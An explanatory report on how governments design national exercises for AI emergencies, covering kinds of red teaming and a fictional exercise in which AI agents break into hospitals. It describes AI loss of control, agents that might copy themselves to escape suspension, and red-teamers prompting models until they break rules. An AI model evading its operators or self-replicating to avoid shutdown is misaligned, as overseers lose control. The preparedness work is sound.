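# Red teaming and scenario exercises for national AI risk planning

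## What a national exercise is and what "red teaming" means

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played the cabinet of a European country. The organisers told them that criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model that their own government had backed, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it.

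An exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency that a government holds to test its plans, train its people or find gaps. It is a national exercise when it involves the centre of government. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), for instance, sorts exercises into three tiers. The top tier activates the central crisis machinery, usually with ministers or senior officials playing their own roles. The middle tier belongs to a single department, and the bottom tier to a region or locality.

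### From discussion to deployment

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants talk, and operations-based ones, in which they do at least part of the work in real time. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* places seminars at the low end of cost and preparation and full-scale exercises at the high end.

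Suppose a government's plan for a crisis like the FlowGPT one depends on ordering a data centre to cut off a customer. Each type of exercise would examine a different part of that plan.

In a seminar, presenters explain the plan and the legal powers behind it, and the audience mostly listens. Someone may discover that two ministries each thought the other held the power. Nobody has to decide anything, though, so a seminar cannot show whether officials could use the plan. (A workshop is a close relative in which the group writes something, such as the text of the order.)

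In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator gives participants a case and sets them problems. They talk through their decisions without moving real resources, and have to settle who signs an order, on what evidence, and whom to warn first. British planners also use a harder variety, the stress test, in which the facilitator presses the players on their assumptions in a more structured way. The annexes to the Cabinet Office's guidance, *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), call this approach "constructively adversarial".

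Unlike most tabletops, a wargame has opposing sides, and each side's decisions change the situation the other faces. For example, the customer, once cut off, moves the attack to a data centre abroad, and the government has to respond. A wargame can therefore test whether a decision still looks good after the other side has reacted. HSEEP has a wider category, the game, which also covers structured play without competing sides.

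Everything described so far is discussion. A drill tests one function in one organisation by carrying it out against a set standard. For example, an official rings the data centre's night number, orders the staff to disconnect a dummy account, and times how long they take. The call would reveal an out-of-date number, which discussion would not. A drill is a narrow test, though, because nothing else is going wrong at the same time.

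A functional exercise restores the pressure of a real event by running several functions together in real time, although the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. Controllers release injects, which are news or events that the players must deal with, from a timed list. Evaluators compare the players' actions with what the plan requires. The exercise tests whether the same staff can issue the order while they brief ministers, answer reporters and sort out contradictory reports from hospitals.

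In a full-scale exercise, agencies deploy people, equipment and communications as they would in a real emergency. This is the only type of exercise that shows whether the engineers arrive, the backup radios work with each other and the night shift turns up. One of the Cabinet Office's sample objectives is to test whether a national crisis cell can run at full capacity for 48 hours. Participants in a three-hour tabletop can only give their opinion on whether it could.

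This sequence is not a ranking. Planners may learn more about strategy from a good wargame in a seminar room than from a full-scale exercise with a rigid script, and HSEEP itself allows them to build up complexity without going through the types in order.

### Four activities called red teaming

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. AI developers later adopted the term, which now covers four activities that need different people and produce different evidence.

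The oldest civilian use is to challenge a plan. A plan red team is made up of people outside the planning group who look for flaws in the plan or its assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), written for civilian departments as well as the armed forces, uses "red team" in this sense. President Obama used such a team in 2011, shortly before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. According to the Associated Press (2011), terrorism experts reviewed the intelligence afresh and ended up more doubtful that bin Laden was there, mainly because they did not think he would risk so many visitors. Obama went ahead, and bin Laden was there. The team had still done its job, which was to make sure the president knew the weakest point of the case when he decided.

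A red cell, by contrast, plays the adversary inside an exercise. The ministry warns that people often confuse red cells with red teams, and British guidance is not quite consistent on the boundary, since the Cabinet Office treats "Playing Red" as a subset of red teaming. In a wargame of a Russian attack on Nato, the military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady played the Russian chief of general staff. Gady said in The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could ‘achieve goals’* that the Russian players won because they knew Germany would hesitate. Inspecting Germany's written plans would not have produced that judgement. An AI model can also play the adversary. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), one played Russia against fifteen Nato defence attachés and senior military representatives.

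Specialists can also run a live adversary test, an authorised attack on working systems that copies the methods of a known kind of attacker. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, ran one against a federal agency in early 2023. Its team imitated a hostile state's hackers and, as CISA (2024) recounts, gave the defenders no notice. The team reached some of the federal agency's most sensitive servers. SecurityWeek reported that the agency's security staff had still not noticed the intrusion when CISA told them about it after five months. In other cases the target asks for the test, as a critical infrastructure operator did in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*.

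The newest activity is model red-teaming, which means probing an AI model for dangerous abilities or harmful outputs. Testers typically receive a list of things the model should not do and try different prompts until it does them. The hacker conference DEF CON hosted a very large public red-teaming event in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the work can now be automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a process in which one model writes the attacks, the target model answers, and another model judges the answers.

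A good result in one of these activities is weak evidence about how the others would turn out. Suppose testers at FlowGPT's developer spend a month trying and failing to make it write an intrusion tool. Their failure is some evidence about FlowGPT in that month, but the cabinet learns nothing from it about the open-weight rival, whether a power company would notice an intruder, or whether any minister has the power to act. In a write-up of a workshop on AI testing, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there is none. CSET (2025) adds that how much a model helps an attacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

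Doing well against a red team also doesn't guarantee a good response in a crisis. An agency may catch every simulated intruder, but the cabinet it answers to may be unable to decide what to do. A plan that holds up under criticism may depend on a telephone line that nobody has tested.

Even the two technical activities barely overlap in published work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers recorded an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses or breaking into it by ordinary hacking. Teams may do work they don't publish, so the real separation may be smaller. Sinha and colleagues want the two activities to merge because, they argue, real attackers take the easiest way in, whether or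 not it runs through the AI. Their opponents think that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own rules and its own channels for reporting flaws. Until that dispute is settled, an official who hears that a system "has passed red teaming" should ask whether that means cyber red teaming, AI red teaming or both.

In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) urged NIST, the US standards body, to define the different types of AI red-teaming and to treat realistic imitation of a well-resourced, persistent adversary as a separate practice. Majumdar and colleagues worry that AI developers have kept the term "red teaming" but dropped the habit of questioning a design before anyone builds it.

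### The AI risks that governments plan for

Four kinds of AI emergency recur in this field, and they put different demands on a government.

The first is misuse in cyberattacks, where criminals or hostile states use a model to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run parts of an attack. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), a French organisation that works on international cooperation, cites a measure of AI cyber capability that was doubling every 4.7 months as of early 2026, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. The forum also argues that officials can now assume that attackers use AI. Much less is known about how much the AI adds and what damage follows, so scenario writers have to base the severity of an attack more on assumption than on evidence.

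Biological misuse means using an AI model to help design or produce a dangerous pathogen. A health ministry may at first see such a crisis as an ordinary outbreak and learn of AI's role only later, if at all. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the pandemic began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

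Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Ordinary cybersecurity planning does not allow for the software itself being the adversary, and Sinha and colleagues see planning against a disloyal insider as the closest parallel. RAND has also rehearsed this case, running a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times before a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe these exercises in their own *Infinite Potential* report.

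Widely used AI systems can also fail without an attack or the AI acting against its instructions. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on one model, a bad update could stop them all at once. Testing components separately gives only limited assurance, because components that are safe individually can interact in unsafe ways, and engineers often struggle to explain why an AI system failed. The Cabinet Office's sample scenario for an office exercise begins with staff losing their computer systems without warning and suspecting a cyberattack they cannot confirm. A national AI failure would probably start similarly, with officials making their first decisions before they know what kind of emergency they face.

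### What an exercise is for

The Cabinet Office tells planners to begin by asking "what is the exercise for?" Exercises are usually run to find gaps that nobody has noticed, train people in their roles, or test whether a plan works. The guidance includes a sample national exercise meant to do all three, with objectives to test the crisis cell, rehearse the staff, improve their understanding of the risk and identify lessons.

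Training people, testing them and finding gaps in a plan need different exercise designs, so these purposes conflict when they are combined in one exercise. People learning a role need to know what it is beforehand, and they benefit from a facilitator who stops the action, explains and lets them try again. Such preparation and help would spoil a test, which needs a standard fixed in advance and preferably little warning. To find gaps, the organisers have to make the scenario harder until the plan fails, and the players have to admit what they do not know. Officials have good reason not to admit this if they expect to be graded. This is presumably why the Cabinet Office's model report states that the exercise was not a test of anyone's competence, and why HSEEP tells facilitators to remind tabletop players that they are in a "no-fault environment".

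Organisers can avoid the conflict by pursuing the purposes at different times. In its 2023 operation, CISA tested the agency in secret for five months, and then its team worked with the defenders to help them improve. Ministers can rarely spare more than an afternoon, so the planners of a ministerial exercise usually have to choose between the purposes.

### The planning cycle

An exercise is one stage in a cycle. A government assesses its risks, writes plans for the serious ones, equips and trains the people who would carry them out, and then runs an exercise. Evaluators write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. The government turns this into corrective actions, each a specific change with an owner and a deadline. The results inform the next assessment, plan and exercise. The next exercise should also check whether the earlier corrections worked.

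A national exercise depends on the steps before and after it. The risk assessment supplies the scenario. For example, the Cabinet Office's sample exercise uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk, from the UK's national security risk assessment. After the exercise, someone has to correct the problems it reveals. Majumdar and colleagues say that AI red teaming becomes a performance without this step, and the same is true of a national exercise with ministers.

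Under American doctrine, planners draw up a schedule of exercises over several years, each building on the last. That pace suits floods, since a river's behaviour changes slowly, but it suits AI much less well. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the capability that the Paris Peace Forum describes would grow nearly sixfold in a year, so a cyber scenario that was the worst plausible case when officials approved it could be an ordinary one by the time they play it. Planners can redo the assessment shortly before each exercise, or write the scenario around a model more capable than any that exists when they start.

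## How an exercise is designed, run and evaluated

American and British planners build exercises in much the same way. The current American doctrine is the 2020 edition of HSEEP. FEMA reviews it every six years or as needed, so a review is due in 2026. In June 2026, the agency asked for public comment on the programme's documentation in the Federal Register (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The British equivalent is the Cabinet Office's guidance, which the UK Resilience Academy now publishes and departments do not have to follow. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has added a similar method. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Romano, 2026) lists its phases as initiation, design, preparation, execution, evaluation and follow-up.

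The following hospital example shows how the method works. Every organisation, time and result in it is fictional. A country has sixty acute hospitals and a written plan for cyberattacks. Its crisis centre wants to know whether the plan would work if AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little human help, broke into hospital computer systems. In the scenario, an unknown party runs the agents on rented cloud computers. The centre chooses a one-morning functional exercise, in which officials make real calls and write real orders but nobody touches a live hospital system.

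### Objectives and the capabilities they test

The Cabinet Office advises planners to reduce the purpose of an exercise to a "master question", a single statement of the problem the exercise should solve. For the hospital exercise, that might be whether the government can stop the agents while keeping the hospitals running.

Objectives turn the master question into things an evaluator can check. Both governments want objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's sample objective, staff of the fictional Central City issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a chemical spill, following a named annex of the city's emergency plan. An evaluator could check this with a watch and a copy of the annex, but would have nothing specific to look for if the objective were "improve coordination on AI".

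The hospital exercise has two objectives:

1. Within 75 minutes of the first confirmed report, the crisis centre issues a lawful order to suspend the cloud accounts that run the agents, and the cloud provider carries it out.
2. Within 60 minutes of the first confirmed report, the health ministry tells every acute hospital which systems to disconnect and which to keep running, and at least nine in ten acknowledge the instruction.

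Each objective tests a response capability, which is something a government must be able to do in a crisis. The first tests whether the government can cut off a cloud customer, and the second whether it can instruct its hospitals. Under HSEEP, planners give each capability a target that specifies a critical task, a size and a time. The target for the first objective is to suspend twelve accounts within 75 minutes. The number of accounts matters because a night engineer who can suspend one account by hand may need a colleague's permission to suspend twelve.

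Planners should base target times on the harm they are trying to prevent. Suppose the agents have reached five hospitals when the first confirmed report arrives and reach another every five minutes, and the health ministry thinks the ambulance service could cope with losing twenty hospitals but no more. The target would then be 75 minutes after the report, when the agents would reach the twentieth hospital. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets planners change the target when the guesses change.

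### The scenario

The Cabinet Office tells planners to derive the scenario from the objectives, and warns against writing the story first and fitting objectives to it. Once planners have chosen a risk, they need conditions that force the players to use the capabilities being tested, and enough technical detail to answer the players' questions. In American practice, this detail goes into a "ground truth" document, and one adviser keeps the facts consistent during play. In the hospital exercise, the document would record how the agents got in, which model they use and what they do when they lose a computer. Without it, two controllers could easily give different answers to the same technical question.

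In the UK Cabinet Office's view, a scenario has to be sensible enough that participants don't dispute it, but it doesn't have to reproduce reality exactly. This is harder to achieve for AI than for floods, because well-informed people disagree about what current models can do, and an exercise can turn into an argument about whether the scenario is possible. Planners can reduce that risk by having the AI developer and an outside laboratory review the scenario in advance. They can also include the disagreement in the exercise, so that players have to act while the experts are still arguing, as they would in a real crisis.

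### The people in the room

The hospital exercise has nine players. The chair comes from the prime minister's office. Four players are officials from the health ministry, the interior ministry, the national cyber agency and the police. The others are a government lawyer, the operations director of a large hospital group, and one representative each from the AI developer whose model the agents use and the cloud provider whose computers the agents run on.

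The people who run the exercise have separate jobs. An exercise director is responsible for the exercise and approves the objectives. Controllers release the injects and keep play moving, preferably from another room. Some of them staff a simulation cell, where they play anyone who is absent, such as a newspaper or a foreign government, and telephone and email the players in that role. Evaluators watch and record but don't take part. A red cell decides what the attackers do, within limits that the director sets. Members of the planning team usually don't play, since they know what is coming.

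The Cabinet Office divides players in its stress tests into colour-coded cells. The blue cell has the main responsibility, the green cell supports it, and the white cell represents people affected by the events. The AI developer and the cloud provider would be in the green cell. But in an AI incident, the supporting organisations may hold most of the facts, because only the developer can see what its customer asked the model to do, and only the cloud provider knows who pays for the computers. In the United States, CISA's playbook for AI security incidents relies on companies sharing such information voluntarily.

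The seats should therefore go to company staff who can read the logs and staff who can authorise their release, rather than to public-affairs managers, who can do neither. Organisers can settle this in advance with a written statement of what each organisation will contribute, which FEMA calls an extent of play agreement. As a precedent, CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft building in Virginia in June 2024 for a four-hour AI tabletop exercise.

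### The list of injects

FEMA calls the timed list a master scenario events list. Each entry gives the time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the response that the planners expect and the objective it serves. The last two columns are a useful discipline, because an inject with no expected response or objective is probably there for drama. These are the six main injects for the hospital exercise:

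| Time | Recipient | Inject | Expected action | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Cyber agency | Two hospitals report that intruders have copied patient records and locked the pharmacy system. | Open an incident and call the health ministry. | 2 |
| 09:15 | All players | Analysts confirm that AI agents on twelve cloud accounts have broken into five hospitals. | Name one organisation to lead the response. | 1 and 2 |
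| 09:30 | AI developer only | Company logs show that one customer, using a false name, directs the agents on all twelve accounts. | Offer the logs to the crisis centre, or supply them when asked. | 1 |
| 09:45 | All players | The developer says its model cannot copy itself to new computers. A university laboratory says it has watched the model do so. | Choose a response that works whichever is right. | 1 |
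| 10:00 | Cloud provider only | The attackers stole one of the twelve accounts from a medical software firm. It also runs radiotherapy bookings for three hospitals. | Tell the crisis centre, which decides whether to suspend it and warns the hospitals. | 1 and 2 |
| 10:20 | Health ministry | A regional hospital group plans to disconnect everything at 11:00, including its link to the ambulance service. | Tell the group which systems to keep running. | 2 |

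Timing for both objectives starts with the 09:15 message. It may also be unclear who should lead the response, which would probably not be a problem in a flood exercise. The incident is a cyberattack, a health emergency, a crime and possibly a failure of an AI product, and the plan for each may name a different lead. If the planners print the lead organisation on the seating plan, they hide a weakness that the exercise could have found. The Cabinet Office's sample exercise for an office similarly makes senior managers unavailable to see who can decide in their absence.

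The private messages at 09:30 and 10:00 test whether officials ask the companies the right questions. The developer keeps the logs to itself until its representative mentions them or someone asks. In many other tabletop exercises, the facilitator reads every new fact aloud, so participants don't have to find anything out.

The experts' disagreement at 09:45 over whether the agents can copy themselves has to affect a decision, or the players can ignore it. If the agents can copy themselves, suspending the accounts one at a time gives them a chance to escape, so the provider should suspend all twelve together. If they can't, the provider has time to check each account first. Suspending all twelve at once works in either case until 10:00, when the players learn that it would also stop the radiotherapy bookings. They then have to decide how much harm to accept to guard against an ability that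 the experts have not agreed exists.

### Keeping the attack moving

Stress tests usually give the defenders more time than AI agents would. In each turn of the British format, the red cell announces what has happened, the blue cell responds, the red cell challenges the response, and the controller sums up. The Cabinet Office suggests spending about 60 per cent of a turn on the response and the challenge, and the attack does not advance during that time.

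This may be tolerable when the attackers are people who also need to meet and sleep. In the hospital exercise, officials who hear the confirmed report at 09:15 and call a meeting for 10:00 will lose nine more hospitals before it starts. Controllers can show this by posting the number of affected hospitals on the wall and raising it every five minutes, whatever the players are discussing. The players may then notice that some decisions cannot wait for a meeting and that someone needs the authority to make them sooner.

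Controllers also need a way to restart a stalled exercise. American planners prepare contingency injects, which controllers release only if the players miss an action that later events depend on. For example, if the hospital exercise has no lead organisation by 10:00, a controller posing as the prime minister's private secretary telephones to ask who is in charge. Evaluators record that the players needed the prompt. When players act earlier than expected, controllers note the time and let them continue.

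*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises run for 743 participants, mostly students. The exercises used a web platform that can release an inject when a team reaches a milestone, such as blocking a particular address, rather than at a set time. Each team could therefore work at its own pace, but an exercise stalled if the team missed an action that the designer had thought obvious.

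Letting players set the pace makes sense in teaching, but it would hide the main difficulty of the hospital case, because the agents would wait for the government to act. It seems better to run the attackers' moves by the clock and tie the consequences of the players' own decisions to milestones. For example, if the provider suspends the medical firm's account, the three hospitals ring to complain a few minutes later, at whatever point in the exercise the suspension happens.

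Someone outside the exercise may overhear one of these calls or see one of the emails and believe that hospitals are under attack. British organisers therefore put the word "exercise" three times at the top of each message.

### Scoring what people say and what they do

Evaluators work from a guide that lists the targets and the critical tasks needed to meet them. They record what participants say in a discussion-based exercise and what participants do in an operations-based one. Under HSEEP, evaluators use those recorded actions to judge whether participants demonstrated a capability.

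Suppose the government held a tabletop on the same scenario six months before the functional exercise. The cloud provider's representative said the company could suspend the accounts in ten minutes, and the government's lawyer said the power to order it existed. An evaluator should mark both points as discussed, because the notes show only that two well-placed people believed them and nobody at the table contradicted them. In the functional exercise, the provider's duty engineer receives a written order, checks that it is genuine and suspends twelve dummy accounts while an evaluator notes the time. The evaluator should mark this part of the capability as demonstrated, and also record that the exercise did not test the effect on real customers.

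The hospital exercise uses three measures, all timed from the confirmed report at 09:15:

| Measure | The clock stops when | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a lead | the crisis log names one organisation in charge | 20 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Instructing hospitals | the 54th of sixty hospitals acknowledges the instruction | 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Suspending the accounts | the provider suspends the last of twelve dummy accounts | 75 minutes | 110 minutes |

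The second measure involves sending a real message to the duty telephone of every acute hospital. The Cabinet Office mentions red, amber and green grades as one way to present such results, but these can hide individual failures. The ministry would get a green for instructing the hospitals even though six had not replied when the clock stopped. In a real attack, those might be the six whose telephones the agents had disabled, so the evaluators should name those hospitals.

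Measuring officials by time also encourages them to rush. An official could meet the third target by signing an unlawful order, or one that stopped cancer treatment without warning. Each timed measure therefore needs a quality check. A lawyer on the evaluation team checks that the order is lawful, and a clinician checks that the instruction to hospitals names the right systems.

Evaluators need more than one source of data to compare. Direct observation catches events as they happen but requires many observers when the players are in several places. Documents are authoritative but slow to review. Feedback forms are easy to hand out, but the answers vary in quality. For the hospital exercise, the best evidence would be the crisis log, the telephone records and the cloud provider's system log, because none of them depends on anyone's memory. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues used records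 when each team reaches each milestone, which makes this sort of comparison easy.

### From the debrief to a corrective action

The players hold a first debrief before they leave the room. American planners call it a hotwash, and British planners call it a hot debrief. The players give their immediate reactions to what went well or badly, and why. The controllers and evaluators then compare notes among themselves. The Cabinet Office recommends a second, "cold" debrief within a few weeks, when the evaluators have analysed their data and can present findings for the participants to challenge.

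Organisers tend to allow too little time for the debrief. Participants in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran consistently wanted a longer one than the schedule allowed, and without a structured debrief they could leave with nothing concrete to act on. Most were students, but busy officials are unlikely to do better.

After the debriefs, analysts rebuild the sequence of events from the records and agree on what happened before they ask why. In the hospital exercise, the players spent 33 of the 110 minutes settling who was in charge and another 22 obtaining the developer's logs, which had been available since 09:30. The lawyers then needed 40 minutes to decide which law allowed the order, and the provider took 15 to check the order and carry it out.

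Evaluators then ask why the longest delay happened, and keep asking until they find a cause the government can change. The lawyers took 40 minutes because three laws might have applied and nobody had compared them. Nobody had compared them because the plan assumed that the cloud provider would act on request. The provider wanted an order because one of the accounts belonged to an innocent customer who might sue. An evaluator who looked only at how long the lawyers took might have recommended hiring more of them.

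The after-action report could put the finding like this:

> **Finding:** The government took 110 minutes to get the accounts suspended, against a target of 75. Choosing a legal basis for the order took 40 of those minutes. **Corrective action:** By 30 November, the interior ministry's chief legal adviser will agree a legal basis for emergency suspension with the health ministry and the cloud provider, and add a draft order to the national plan. By 31 January, the adviser will run an unannounced drill in which the duty lawyer has 10 minutes to complete the order.

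The action has an owner and two deadlines, and it ends with a test. FEMA's own sample is weaker on testing. In it, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what after a chemical spill. The sample has dates for preparing the seminar, but the city could mark the action complete once the seminar was over, even if participants were still confused.

The hospital action alone would not meet the target, because cutting the legal work from 40 minutes to 10 only brings the total down to 80 minutes. The government also has to agree on a lead in advance. If it then names one within the 20 minutes allowed, the total falls to 67 minutes.

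### Building up to a full-scale exercise

Within its multi-year schedule of exercises, FEMA wants organisations to deal with known shortfalls before they exercise a capability. In the hospital case, the tabletop revealed that the health ministry had no list of night telephone numbers for hospitals, so the ministry compiled one and ran a drill. Staff rang all sixty hospitals after midnight, found seventeen wrong numbers and corrected them. This is why the ministry met its target in the functional exercise. The government did not run a drill for the order to the cloud provider, because everyone at the tabletop had sounded confident about it, and it missed its target for that order by 35 minutes.

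A full-scale exercise, the most expensive type, would come last. Some hospital wards would switch to paper records, ambulances would divert, and police officers would go to the data centre. The Cabinet Office suggests that a large live exercise may be the culmination of a long effort to build a capability. It also recommends a safety team with the authority to stop the exercise, which would be essential with real patients in the building. A tabletop needs much less preparation. The sample timetable in the Cabinet Office's annexes allows eight weeks between the first planning meeting and the exercise.

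A government that starts with the largest exercise spends a lot of money finding faults it could have found cheaply. Suppose several hundred nurses, drivers and police officers are in position when the two ministries begin to argue about which of them is in charge. Nine people around a table would have had the same argument six months earlier. Everyone else waits until the controllers announce that the government's order to the provider has gone out, so that the exercise can continue. The exercise then no longer tests whether the government could have issued the order, and it doesn't reveal later faults, such as the provider's night staff being unable to authenticate it. The organisers are also unlikely to get the same people together again soon to check that the faults have been fixed.

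AI agents improve while the sequence is under way, though. Suppose that by the full-scale exercise, eighteen months after the tabletop, newer agents reach another hospital every two minutes instead of every five. They would get to the twentieth in 30 minutes, so meeting the 75-minute target, as the improved procedure does at 67 minutes, would no longer protect the ambulance service. The government would have to consider letting the cloud provider suspend accounts first and seek the order afterwards, which is a different plan and needs its own tabletop.

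Planners can shorten the sequence without abandoning it. A drill such as ringing the cloud provider's emergency number needs little preparation, so planners can run it in the same week as the tabletop. The Cabinet Office also allows one of its top-tier exercises each year to include some live activity. In the hospital case, ministers could discuss the attack in the crisis centre while the provider's night engineer, in another city, tried to suspend twelve dummy accounts.

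## Choosing the scenarios

A government that holds one ministerial exercise a year must choose one emergency from dozens. The Cabinet Office advises deriving the story from the objectives, but this only helps once officials have decided which risks to set objectives for. There are two main ways to decide. Under likelihood-based choice, officials rank risks by probability and harm, and rehearse those at the top. Under capability-based choice, they write a varied set of possible crises, work out what the government would have to do in each, and rehearse the capabilities that many of the crises require.

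### The case for ranking risks

The argument for ranking risks is that ministers have limited time, so they should spend it on the risks that threaten the most harm. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes a briefing for the health secretary who took office in 2018, in which officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000.

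Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is too high, because most influenza pandemics would be milder than the worst case. But the government's other scenario for infectious disease, an outbreak of a new illness, involved only a few hundred deaths. Even if such an outbreak killed 200 people every year, influenza would rank above it as long as the average pandemic killed more than about 6,700.

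One objection is that expected harm measures the size of a risk, but an exercise is only worth holding if it can change something. A country that floods every winter may have little left to learn from another flood exercise.

Ranking also needs estimates good enough to put the risks in order. Hydrologists have long records of floods, but for advanced AI, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident in the next two years at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 200,000. The incident might top the list on the first estimate, but the second would exclude it under the rule used in the UK's 2019 assessment, which, as Hallett notes, left out any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening within a year or two.

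Defenders of ranking can reply that a poor estimate is better than a hidden one. Officials who decline to estimate probabilities will still rehearse a cyberattack rather than an asteroid strike because they think a cyberattack is more likely. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake, since very unlikely events can have huge impacts. Multiplying likelihood by impact already allows for this, but his objection is stronger against cut-offs, which remove an unlikely risk however bad it would be.

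Ministers rehearse one specific scenario, on the assumption that it represents the other forms the risk could take. That assumption failed in the UK.

### Influenza as a planning assumption

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. They contained two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 versions, influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, while an emerging disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based the emerging disease scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and they assumed that the influenza scenario could represent any disease that spread further.

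Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, so planners concentrated on coping with mass illness instead of preventing it. The emerging-disease scenario assumed that contact tracing would work, but only on a small outbreak. Neither scenario prompted anyone to ask what it would take to trace contacts across a whole country. Exercise Cygnus, the government's large pandemic exercise of 2016, also used influenza.

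Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach, telling the inquiry that no government could plan for everything, that the secretariat did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting capabilities quickly as events unfolded. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out exotic risks. But SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had appeared within the previous two decades, and Hallett concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable.

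Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, so the ranking was sound. The mistake was to go from the top risk to a single scenario. A government can keep ranking risks and avoid this mistake by writing several scenarios for each major risk, as Hallett recommends. The UK's 2022 assessment included more generic pandemic scenarios.

AI planners could easily repeat the mistake. If the standard scenario is a criminal misusing a commercial model, ministers will get used to calling the developer, which won't help if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. Countermeasures also do harm. British planners had not assessed the risks of a lockdown, and the lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020. A government that switches off a model used by hospitals and banks could do similar damage, so an AI scenario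 should include the effects of the response.

### The fifteen American scenarios

In the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Homeland Security Council developed fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were terrorist attacks, from a nuclear bomb to contaminated food. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

Officials did not rank these scenarios, although they look like the product of a ranking distorted by a recent shock. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in *Homeland Security* (2005). Officials told the GAO that they had focused on consequences because the probability of a terrorist attack was so uncertain. They left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, partly because responders already had well-tested capabilities for them. Some state and local officials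 objected that the set did not reflect any assessment of risk. The scenarios are therefore better evidence about choosing scenarios on the basis of capabilities than about ranking them.

The Department of Homeland Security listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged them into about 1,600. It judged about 300 of these critical and grouped them into 36 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the dominance of terrorism skewed the result. The GAO's analysis suggests that the skew was limited, because 30 of the 36 capabilities applied equally to natural and accidental disasters. The exceptions were mostly in prevention, which relies on measures such as arrests that don't work against natural disasters. *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities*, a later document, matches every capability on the final list to one in the scheme that replaced it. Much of the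 scenarios' influence therefore probably outlasted them.

The imbalance matters more for exercises because an exercise usually plays only one scenario, while a list can include fifteen. *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) made its set of scenarios the design basis for the national exercise programme, although agencies could still write their own. The sensible reason for a common set was that two agencies rehearsing the same kind of attack with very different casualty numbers will reach different conclusions about what they need.

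An error in a shared assumption can also affect every plan that relies on it. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists 87,000 deaths for the influenza scenario. DomPrep, an emergency-preparedness publication, called the scenario's assumptions irresponsibly optimistic and compared it to a bad seasonal flu. British planners assumed more than eight times as many deaths in a country with about a fifth of the US population.

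Including a scenario does not guarantee readiness for it. A major hurricane was one of the fifteen scenarios, and Hurricane Katrina struck within weeks of the GAO report's release. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue for years over whether federal policy had helped or hindered the emergency services.

### The case for sampling many futures

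The argument for capability-based choice starts from the claim that nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI crisis is, and this is where the argument for ranking scenarios is weakest. Even the most likely crisis probably won't happen as written, so a plan that closely fits one scenario is a poor choice.

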